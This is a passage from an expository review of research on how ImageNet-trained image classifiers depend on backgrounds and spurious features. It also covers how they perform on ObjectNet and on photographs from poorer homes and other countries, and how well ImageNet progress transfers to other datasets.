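The drop in accuracy in the last row is the difference between the two rows above it. The network trained on ImageNet scores 20 points lower on random backgrounds than on the unaltered pictures, but it loses 14 of those points even when the new background fits the object. Rough edges from the cutting and pasting probably cause much of that 14-point drop. Across all the networks tested, changing the background class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

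ImageNet's narrow classes seem to explain only a small part of the difference between the two columns. They could make backgrounds less useful, since grass cannot help a network tell one terrier from another. But when Xiao and colleagues trained on the same pictures with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, the loss shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Quadrupling the amount of data had almost no effect either, and they left the difference unexplained.

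Two of their other results are less alarming than they sound. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that makes the network choose the background's class. This is a worst case, because one such background is enough for an object to count. They also estimate that one network needs the background for 35% of the test pictures, which it classifies correctly when whole but gets wrong when the object is on a random background. Pasting the object onto a new background must itself cause some of those failures.

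Training a network on objects with random backgrounds reduced its dependence on the background. It scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, and it beat the ordinary network by 17.3 points on pictures with random backgrounds and 22.3 points on pictures with next-class backgrounds. It was less accurate on unaltered pictures, where the background would have helped.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also lost less accuracy when the background did not match the object. So progress on the benchmark did not come simply from exploiting backgrounds more.

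### Related and unrelated backgrounds

A random background may be almost right for an object or completely implausible. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ordered backgrounds by how closely they relate to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs with software that fills the hole to match its surroundings, then inserted objects from 918 classes.

Their measure of distance uses the networks' own weights. The last layer of a network has a list of weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, put on a common scale across ten networks and then averaged. A hen is therefore close to other birds and far from a television.

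All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing between 9 and 19 percentage points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. CLIP showed the same decline, so learning from captions had not removed the dependence on backgrounds. Natural scenes mostly made unrelated objects harder to recognize, but for some scenes of rooms and other human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

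The result depends on the measure of relatedness. Bersch and colleagues got the steady decline when they used the similarity that image models learn for telling classes apart, but different curves when they used the classes' positions in WordNet or the meanings of their names. The result is therefore somewhat circular, although the decline also appeared with features from networks trained without ImageNet's labels.

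From the backgrounds alone, six of the models predicted the exact class of the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The software that filled the holes may have contributed to this accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because it learns its own associations and might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which should have caught errors as visible as an insect but perhaps not fainter traces of these associations.

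They also looked inside one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some of its mistakes, the network had detected the object, since many image patches indicated the correct class, but its final answer was still wrong. Giving those patches more weight raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to study the problem.

### When a background is a fair clue

Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary to recognize an object that is blurred or distorted. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, says that context can both help and hurt recognition. A keyboard is usually next to a monitor, so the monitor helps to identify a blurred keyboard, but a model that relies on the monitor may miss a keyboard that appears without one.

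The cow and camel example shows how much weight a background deserves. If cows and camels are equally common and the two clues are independent within each class, the odds multiply:

odds of cow against camel = odds from the outline × odds from the background

Grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1 if 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on it. A clear view of a camel might favour "camel" by 1,000 to 1, and then the answer should still be "camel", by about 53 to 1. In a blurred picture, where the outline favours "camel" by only 2 to 1, the answer should be "cow". (The figures for the outline are invented.)

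Using the background is reasonable if the 19-to-1 odds also hold where people use the model, and a shortcut if they don't. Even where the odds hold, a model can make mistakes by giving the background more weight than they justify.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a feature harmful if it often accompanies a class and is enough to make a model choose that class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the model labels an empty one "hummingbird", but not if it only makes the model slightly more confident about a hummingbird that is there.

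### Feeders without hummingbirds

To find harmful features across all 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues started from the last layer of a ResNet-50, which computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of data varies, to rewrite this sum:

score for "hummingbird" = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

Each α is the contribution of one pattern that varies among the hummingbird pictures. For each pattern, a program started from a plain grey picture and changed it to make that α as large as possible. For one of the patterns, the result looked like a bird feeder with no bird. (This works only with a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, since an ordinary network produces meaningless noise.)

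A researcher then examined the ten most promising patterns in each class and the training pictures that showed them most strongly. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes.

A feeder is fully visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. Similarly, graffiti often appears with freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves with koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues searched a large photo collection and the web for pictures that showed the feeder, graffiti or leaves without the animal or freight car, and found many that four different networks all misclassified. Some networks labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

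Most of these errors don't affect accuracy on ImageNet's own test set, because an empty feeder belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. They lower the score only when two classes are pictured with the same thing. For example, jets of water are more common in training pictures of fireboats than of fountains, and models label many fountains "fireboat".

Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet from 75 pictures of each of 100 companions, such as the feeder that often appears with hummingbirds. The pictures show the companion alone. In the hummingbird test, each real hummingbird picture is paired with each feeder picture, and the score is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the hummingbird picture the higher probability of "hummingbird". A perfect model scores 1. After training on the usual 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 and ViT-B, a vision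 transformer, scored 0.850. When the same designs trained first on the larger ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, their scores rose to 0.910 and 0.917.

The class list may be part of the reason. The larger ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, and a network trained to tell feeders from hummingbirds gains less from confusing the two. But these networks also trained on many more pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the class list. Flags still misled the networks on the class "flagpole", even though "flag" had been a class in their earlier training.

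The scores are weak evidence of how often such errors happen in practice, because the researchers kept a picture only if at least two of four chosen networks had misclassified it. Two people also confirmed that each picture showed the companion without the object.

The researchers also offer a simple repair, which sets α to zero whenever a harmful pattern would raise the score. It improved the score of their ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the lost accuracy had come from test pictures that no longer showed the object. In several classes, such as "puck" and "balance beam", cropping often removes the object, and the network had been getting the answer from what was left.

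### ConceptScope's count of companions

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches a dataset for things that often appear alongside a class's object, without a person examining each class. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts CLIP's representation of each image patch into a long list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any given patch. Ideally, each number corresponds to one visible thing, such as a turtle shell or sand.

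To decide whether a shell is part of what makes a picture a sea turtle, the program hides the shell, then shows only the shell, and records how confident CLIP is each time:

necessity = confidence in the whole picture / confidence without the shell

sufficiency = confidence in the shell alone / confidence in the whole picture

Concepts with a high average of the two values are targets, and the rest are context. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its strength in the pictures of a class is at least one standard deviation above the average for that class's context concepts.

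About 75% of the ImageNet pictures labelled "leatherback sea turtle" show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. These turtles live at sea, so the proportions reflect where photographers can easily reach them. The program also found that necklaces in ImageNet often hang on mannequins and that bridegrooms tend to appear in East Asian settings.

Choi and Lim count an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across ImageNet and two datasets of scenes and food. A stricter threshold would give fewer. The count measures only how often a concept appears with a class, so it cannot be compared with Neuhaus and colleagues' 322 features, which had to change a network's prediction to be counted.

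Choi and Lim then tested whether bias concepts affect the accuracy of 34 ImageNet-trained models. They divided the test pictures of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and the bias concepts were each stronger or weaker than in the average training picture. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, followed by a strong target with weak bias concepts, a weak target with strong bias concepts, and both weak. The order was the same on a set of sketches.

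Models therefore did better with a clear turtle away from the beach than with an unclear turtle on the beach, which suggests the object matters more than its usual companion. The companion still seems to help when the object is equally clear. But the comparison used unedited photographs, and those without the usual companion may be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle. The concepts also come from CLIP, which learned its own associations from the web.

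### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

All of these studies use pictures that somebody chose to put online. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to take new ones. Workers on Mechanical Turk photographed objects in their own homes. A program randomly picked the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), the viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations for the object.

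The instructions named the object in a few words but usually showed no example, so that workers wouldn't look for a typical one. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and workers matched the box's orientation to within about 20 degrees. Some held the object in place and others propped it up.

5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked every one and kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, apparently because the workers didn't own the object. The researchers removed these partly because models classified them very easily.

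ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's images than on ImageNet's images of the same classes. Seven people who named the objects they saw in each scene were right about 95% of the time. Their task was easier because they could name several objects, while a network's top answer had to match the one label.

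Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three controls. For ResNet-152, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. To get these figures, they ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged, which produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. With about 164 pictures per class and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four equal rooms more than ten points ahead of the worst, and the best of three viewpoints about ten points ahead. The same problem affects their claim that accuracy returns almost to normal under only the best conditions.

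The controls may well matter, but ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in other ways. People took its pictures with phones in their homes, under indoor lighting and with whatever else was in the room. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures, making a single exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, and to 50% with 64. They note that eight pictures usually help far more on other datasets, and conclude that the difficulty does not come from a superficial difference in style. However, retraining only the last layer leaves the network's features unchanged, so the experiment cannot show what the network could learn from more thorough training.

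### How much of the drop is clutter

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the networks were trained on pictures of single objects but tested on pictures of whole rooms. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the networks only what was inside. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures.

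The gain was larger in Borji's own tests, at 20 to 30 points, because his scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones. Accuracy on bananas improved the most visibly, from 26.88% to 70.3%. By the more cautious figure, clutter and small objects explain about a quarter to a third of the original drop. Borji calculates that at least 15 points of the gap remain even after adding 30 points to the best published result.

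The boxes have the opposite effect on ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found that models lose accuracy when they see only the largest object. ImageNet's surroundings usually suit the object, so removing them discards useful information, whereas ObjectNet's rooms are random and mostly a distraction. Cropping to the box also makes the object larger, which could help by itself.

Some of the remaining errors come from the pictures and their labels. Borji found wrong labels, hands covering most of the object, and objects he thought people could hardly recognise, such as a tennis racket seen from an unhelpful angle. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least about 2% of the pictures have wrong labels, and 2% is too few to explain much of the gap.

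Models trained on other data do much better. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version of CLIP scored 66.32% on whole ObjectNet pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 36.18%. On ImageNet, the two were almost equal, at 75.03% and 75.75%. CLIP dates from 2021 and newer models probably score higher, so its result shows only that the original drop was not a fixed limit on image classification.

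### What typical framing teaches

ObjectNet changes the viewpoint by tens of degrees, but much smaller changes can also affect a network. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often the network's prediction changed. They tested six versions of well-known convolutional networks on 1,000 pictures.

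They did this in several ways. In one, they cropped the photograph, as in training, and moved the crop by one pixel. In another, they shrank the whole photograph, placed it somewhere on a black square and moved it by one pixel. The table shows how often the answer changed for networks from the two software packages they used.

| Network | Package | Ordinary crop moved | Small picture on black moved |
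|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

People could not see the difference between the two pictures, and unlike in an adversarial attack, nobody had searched for a change that would fool the network.

One cause is the networks' design. The same filters are applied at every position, so shifting a picture should shift the responses by the same amount. But most such networks also save computation by keeping only some positions from one layer to the next. Suppose a filter responds strongly only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps every second position. The network then detects the eye at even positions and misses it at odd ones. In InceptionResNetV2 these reductions multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so an identical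 response is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 shifts (60 × 60).

Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops teaches networks to ignore movement only in pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers centre their subject and let it fill much of the frame, so even random crops show mostly large objects. A network can therefore learn that a large dog remains a dog when it moves slightly, without learning the same for a small dog in the corner.

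The table fits this explanation, since the small pictures caused two to three times as many changes. The black border was also unfamiliar to the networks, but their predictions still changed often when Azulay and Weiss filled it with colours from the photograph. Their two proposed remedies, blurring the responses before discarding positions and varying the training pictures more, helped only partly.

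In MNIST, the dataset's makers had centred the digits, but in ImageNet the photographers did the centring before anyone began to collect the pictures.

Other tests have found similar limits for size and viewpoint. In the 2017 robotics study *Are we done with object recognition?*, a person moved objects towards and away from a robot's camera, and ImageNet-trained networks tended to fail when the object was far away and therefore appeared small.

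Photographs mostly show objects from the front, since few people photograph the back of a television, for example. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, used them to vary the viewpoint. The researchers rendered each object from 12 random directions, on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. Vision models did far worse on a single random view than when recognising the object in any of the 12 views counted as a success. This comparison exaggerates the effect of viewpoint, because 12 attempts would help even if all the views were equally hard. But the objects' surroundings can't explain the gap, because the background was plain.

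### Zooming in

If framing causes many of the errors, a better crop should correct them. Taesiri and colleagues made 324 versions of each test picture by scaling it to 36 sizes and cropping around nine positions. They counted a picture as solved if a network classified at least one version correctly. By this measure, a vision transformer solved 98.91% of ImageNet when ReaL's extra labels also counted as correct.

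A model that gets 324 attempts at each image, one per version, can succeed by guessing. On ObjectNet, it could name each of the 113 shared classes in turn, and one of its answers would always be right. Taesiri and colleagues therefore also report results for the 36 most useful versions.

| Model | ImageNet, standard crop | ImageNet, best of 36 | ObjectNet, standard crop | ObjectNet, best of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
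| Naming classes at random | 0.1% | 3.60% | 0.9% | 31.85% |
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 85.19% | 14.23% | 49.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 36.18% | 69.60% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 95.05% | 30.89% | 70.30% |
| CLIP | 75.03% | 94.19% | 66.32% | 89.59% |

For ResNet-50, the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet shrinks from about 40 points to 25. This is partly because random guesses are right far more often with 113 classes than with 1,000, and partly because ImageNet scores have little room to rise. Framing therefore probably explains at most about 15 of the 40 points, close to Borji's lower estimate.

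Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer networks may have improved largely by learning which part of an image to focus on, since even AlexNet can correctly classify 85% of ImageNet images when given a good crop. But someone who already knows the correct label has to choose that crop. AlexNet also misclassifies other crops of the same image, and the experiment provides no way to pick the right prediction without knowing the label.

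The study also found that ObjectNet has its own framing bias. Models correctly classified up to 23 percentage points more of its pictures from crops around the centre than from crops elsewhere, compared with about one to five points for ImageNet. Workers held their phones upright and aimed at the object, so it tends to be in the middle of a tall picture. A model could therefore gain accuracy on ObjectNet by zooming in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects at unusual rotations. Zooming in helped all the ImageNet-trained networks but not CLIP, which seems to need some background around an object.

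### Factors recorded on ImageNet itself

ObjectNet controls three factors and lets the others vary. *ImageNet-X* (2022) instead records how existing ImageNet pictures vary. Trained annotators compared all 50,000 validation pictures and 12,000 training pictures with three typical pictures of the same class. For each picture, they marked which of 16 factors made it different, including pose, style, partial hiding of the object, and an unusual type or breed. They could mark several factors and also described the differences in words.

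Researchers can use these labels to compare error rates. For example, they can compare a model's error rate on pictures of objects in unusual poses with its overall error rate. This can show which factors accompany errors but not which cause them, because an object in an unusual pose may also be small or partly hidden.

The typical pictures were the three in each class that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. 115 models more accurate than the ResNet-50 averaged 99.4% on these pictures, so nearly all of their errors must fall on pictures that differ from the typical ones. The models' agreement also suggests that "typical" here means easy for networks trained on ImageNet to classify, and a person might choose different pictures as the best examples of a class.

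## ImageNet-trained models on pictures from other countries and other fields

ImageNet has no record of where its photographs were taken. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used clues such as web addresses and surrounding text to infer the country of many photographs in the full collection, not just the competition classes. About 45% of the pictures they could place came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, even though ImageNet's makers had repeated their searches in Chinese. The exact shares are uncertain because some countries' pictures may be easier to place than others, but this bias is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

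To see whether this affects recognition, Shankar and colleagues asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of people from their own communities. An ImageNet-trained network was much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in ImageNet's test pictures, and it often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. Most of its wrong labels were kinds of clothing. Yet when the researchers checked which pixels had influenced the network, the face stood out in every picture they examined, and they could not explain why.

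The study mainly covered classes involving people, and some of these showed little difference between countries. It may also understate the problem, because the workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers. The pictures that classifiers find hardest may never have appeared in the results.

### Soap that looks like food

Photographers for the Dollar Street project took pictures of household objects in 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on 20,455 of these photographs, covering 117 classes. Five were commercial services and the sixth was a ResNet trained on Tencent ML Images, another public dataset, so the results concern image recognition in general rather than ImageNet alone. Human annotators counted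 a system's answer as correct if they thought any of its first five guesses matched the label.

All six systems were less accurate on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower for homes in Somalia and Burkina Faso than for those in the United States.

DeVries and colleagues suggest several causes:

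- **The objects look different.** All six systems labelled a photograph of soap from Nepal as food.
- **The rooms are different.** A toothbrush may be somewhere other than a bathroom if the home has none, so a model that relies on sinks and tiles loses a useful clue.
- **Dataset makers search in English.** On Flickr, "wedding" and "spices" return visibly different pictures from their Hindi translations. An English search can therefore miss a country's typical objects even when the word has an exact translation.

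They identified these causes by looking at examples and did not measure how much each contributes. They partly separated income from location by repeating the analysis on 2,221 pictures from India. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so the country alone does not explain the gap.

Some of the errors also come from Dollar Street's labels, which often describe what an object is for. A pot used to keep food cool can be labelled "refrigerator", and a model that calls it a pot is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by giving each picture two descriptions. A straw mat labelled "bed", for example, is described as both an "object used for sleeping" and a "straw mat". Such labels are probably more common for poorer homes. If so, the measured gap overstates how much worse the systems are at recognising what is in the picture.

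### Whether better models close the gap

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a collection of household objects from six regions. On average, a model that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet scored about 15 points higher on ObjectNet, but only about 5 points higher on Dollar Street.

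Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose unevenly, almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. Neither larger models nor more training data reduced it.

The tripling is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that recognises very little cannot have a large gap in accuracy between regions. Suppose a weak model scores 10% on European pictures and 5% on African ones, while a strong model scores 40% and 20%. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, although both models are twice as accurate on European pictures as on African ones. A user in Africa is better off with the strong model but gains less than a user in Europe.

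On GeoDE, accuracy in the two regions rose at similar rates, and a higher ImageNet score did not predict a smaller or larger gap. The gap was 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. Dollar Street may show a different trend because it was designed to cover very different incomes, so comparing its regions may partly mean comparing rich and poor homes.

Richards and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, using Dollar Street's training pictures.

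| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Gap between regions on Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Accuracy on GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Gap between regions on GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

The features stayed the same, so the network must already have extracted much of the information it needed. Some of the improvement on Dollar Street probably comes from learning its unusual labels, such as "refrigerator" for a pot. That explanation works less well for GeoDE, which has different classes and supplied no training pictures. The study predates current multimodal language models, so it did not measure their gaps.

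### Three things that could carry over

The claim that progress on ImageNet carries over to other pictures can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. A model may keep its accuracy, the better of two models may stay better, or the features a network learned may remain useful after retraining.

The results above count against the claim about accuracy, since a model can do well on ImageNet and still recognise less than a quarter of Dollar Street's objects. But they support the claim about rankings. A straight line based on ImageNet scores explains 93% of the variation in the models' Dollar Street scores, so the better ImageNet models were usually better there too. Models also scored lower on the rebuilt test sets but ranked in nearly the same order.

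A hospital or a wildlife project, however, has its own classes and would normally retrain a network before using it. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, studied this case with 16 convolutional networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They used 12 other datasets, including food, pets, flowers, cars and scenes, and trained each network in three ways:

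1. They kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them.
2. They started from the ImageNet weights and continued training the whole network, which is called fine-tuning.
3. They trained the same design from random weights, without ImageNet.

They converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a gain of one point means more near 100% than near 50%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. They then averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets and calculated the correlation between these averages and the networks' ImageNet results. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

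The correlation was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, which is strong evidence that rankings carry over to these datasets after retraining. When models were trained from random weights, the correlation was 0.55 overall. It was 0.29 for the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training pictures, too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.86 for the larger ones.

The 0.99 correlation also depends on how the networks were trained. Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used publicly available versions instead, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. Some of those versions had been trained with techniques such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from being fully confident. These techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they could reduce accuracy on the other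 datasets by about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. ImageNet accuracy can therefore be a poor guide for choosing a downloaded network, at least if its features will stay fixed.

### Camera traps, leaves and microscopes

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* that all 12 of those datasets came from the web. They fine-tuned 19 networks, including three vision transformers, on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers only the networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Its last column gives the average gain from ten extra points of ImageNet accuracy, with each dataset's measure on a 0-to-100 scale.

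| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify 15 kinds of animal | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Find proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Recognise four plant diseases | 0.12 | 0.2 |
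| EuroSAT | Classify land from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

With all 19 networks included, ImageNet accuracy seems to predict performance well, because the oldest networks do badly on most tasks. Among the newer ones, a better ImageNet score brings little or no improvement on four of the six datasets.

The line for EuroSAT is probably flat because the task has no room for improvement, as every network above 60% on ImageNet scores at least 98.5%. The eye photographs do leave room for improvement. The best entry in a public competition scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with a ResNet-50 after adding training data, enlarging the pictures and varying them more. The deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same changes.

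Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets, which removes much of the noise, while each correlation in the table comes from one dataset, so comparing the two studies needs some care. With at most 19 networks, a correlation must be above about 0.46 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the six is. The table therefore cannot prove that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy do no better on these tasks, but the small gains in the last column suggest that any advantage is minor. Fang and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 with their own setup and again found a strong correlation, so their methods are unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies' results.

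They suspect that the web is the common factor, since pictures from the web resemble each other. But visual similarity does not explain everything, because microscope images look nothing like ImageNet and gained the most, while photographs of cassava leaves look much more like it and gained almost nothing. The researchers tested the camera-trap models at the training locations, so that result covers only familiar places.

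Model rankings can also change without any retraining. *LOVM* (2023), a paper on predicting the best vision-language model for a task, reports that ranking these models by ImageNet accuracy does not capture how their order changes from dataset to dataset.

### ImageNot

Researchers developed many network designs to do well on ImageNet, so a different benchmark might have favoured different designs. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with *ImageNot*, a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but with different classes and pictures collected in a different way.

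ImageNot's classes are nouns from WordNet that don't belong to any ImageNet class. Its pictures come from LAION-5B, a web collection of five billion, and were chosen by their captions, much as Shirali and Hardt chose the pictures for LAIONet. RoBERTa, a language model that has never been trained on pictures, compared the captions with descriptions of the classes. Nobody checked the results by eye, so ImageNot has many more wrong labels than ImageNet. It also lacks ImageNet's dense groups of similar classes, such as the dog breeds.

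Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six designs from random weights on ImageNot: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the best on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets. Each design's improvement over AlexNet, measured as a ratio, was also about the same on both.

Wrong labels could produce much of this pattern. If 40% of a test set's labels were random, two models that would otherwise score 85% and 57% would score about 51% and 34%, in the same order and with the same ratio. This is why Salaudeen and Hardt consider rankings a better test than accuracy of whether a benchmark's results hold elsewhere.

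The experiment is good evidence that ImageNet's particular classes and careful labelling did not determine which designs performed better. But the six designs span about a decade, and few people would have expected AlexNet to beat ConvNeXt on any similar dataset. Closely matched designs would be a harder test. The designs also needed new training settings to work well on ImageNot, and Salaudeen and Hardt gave each the same budget for finding them. The original settings may therefore have been more specific to ImageNet than the designs were.

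ImageNot has different classes and labelling from ImageNet, but its pictures also come from the web, so it does not contradict the results on camera traps and medical pictures.

### What the learned features are worth

To find out whether training on ImageNet helped, researchers have to compare a pretrained network with one of the same design trained from random weights. None of these rankings includes that comparison.

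Kornblith and colleagues made this comparison for 192 combinations of network and dataset, and the pretrained network was more accurate in 189. It also needed only about one-seventeenth as many training steps to get close to its best result. But the benefit almost disappeared for cars and aircraft. Their best network identified 93.3% of car models with pretraining and 92.7% without. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset does, but it has only ten classes of car, compared with 196. Sorting cars into those ten classes hardly requires a network to learn what distinguishes one model year from the next.

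Medical pictures differ more from those in ImageNet. An ImageNet picture usually has one obvious subject, whereas a doctor looking for diabetic eye disease searches a large photograph of the retina for tiny red dots. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues compared standard networks with much smaller ones they designed, called CBR, on about 200,000 retinal photographs and again on only 5,000. The retinal scores in the table are the probability, in percent, that a network gives a higher risk to a random picture with serious disease than to a random one without.

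| Network | ImageNet accuracy (first five choices) | All pictures, random start | All pictures, pretrained | 5,000 pictures, random start | 5,000 pictures, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.0% | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| CBR-LargeT | 77.5% | 96.2 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CBR-LargeW | 75.1% | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

When the networks were trained on all the pictures, pretraining made almost no difference, and networks that did far worse on ImageNet came within a point of ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, pretraining improved the detection of fluid in the lungs for all five networks tested, in some cases by almost five points, but made four of the five worse at detecting consolidation, where lung tissue fills with material such as pus. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) also describes uneven results in medicine and suggests that ImageNet features suit grey-scale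 scans least. But pretraining also helped little with the retinal photographs, which are in colour.

Raghu and colleagues found that the networks reused ImageNet features mainly in their lowest layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges. They attribute the larger benefit of pretraining with 5,000 pictures mostly to ResNet-50's size, since a big network is hard to train on so little data and the small ones barely gained. But the pretrained ResNet-50 still scored highest of the three, so a clinic with only a few thousand labelled photographs would have had good reason to start from an ImageNet-trained network.

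## Can a network tell which dataset a picture came from?

Two collections of ordinary web pictures may look alike to a person. To find out whether they differ, researchers label each picture with the name of its dataset, train a classifier on these labels and test it on new pictures. With three datasets of equal size, guessing is right 33.3% of the time. If all three were random samples from the same supply of pictures, no classifier could reliably do better.

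Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Their 12 datasets included ImageNet, Tiny Images and PASCAL VOC. A simple classifier, given only summaries of each picture's edges and layout, clearly beat the 8% expected from guessing. This is partly unsurprising because some of the datasets were narrow, such as UIUC Cars, which covers a single kind of object.

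In their second experiment, they trained models to recognise an object, such as a car, on one dataset and tested them on others. The models tended to do well on new pictures from their own dataset and poorly on the others. Adding training pictures from other datasets often made a model worse on its original test set, although more data usually helps.

The second experiment is more informative for anyone who wants to use a model. If every picture in a dataset had a faint blue tint, a classifier could identify that dataset every time, but a car detector might work just as well without the tint.

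### Six large collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on much larger collections:

- **YFCC:** 100 million pictures from Flickr
- **CC:** 12 million pictures with accompanying texts from the web
- **DataComp:** 1 billion pictures with texts from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages
- **LAION:** 2 billion pictures with texts, also from Common Crawl
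- **WIT:** 11.5 million pictures with texts from Wikipedia
- **ImageNet:** the full collection of 14 million

Networks can usually tell these collections apart, even though researchers use them as varied, general-purpose training data. Liu and He took a million training pictures and 10,000 test pictures from each. On YFCC, CC and DataComp, a ConvNeXt identified the right dataset 84.7% of the time. AlexNet reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

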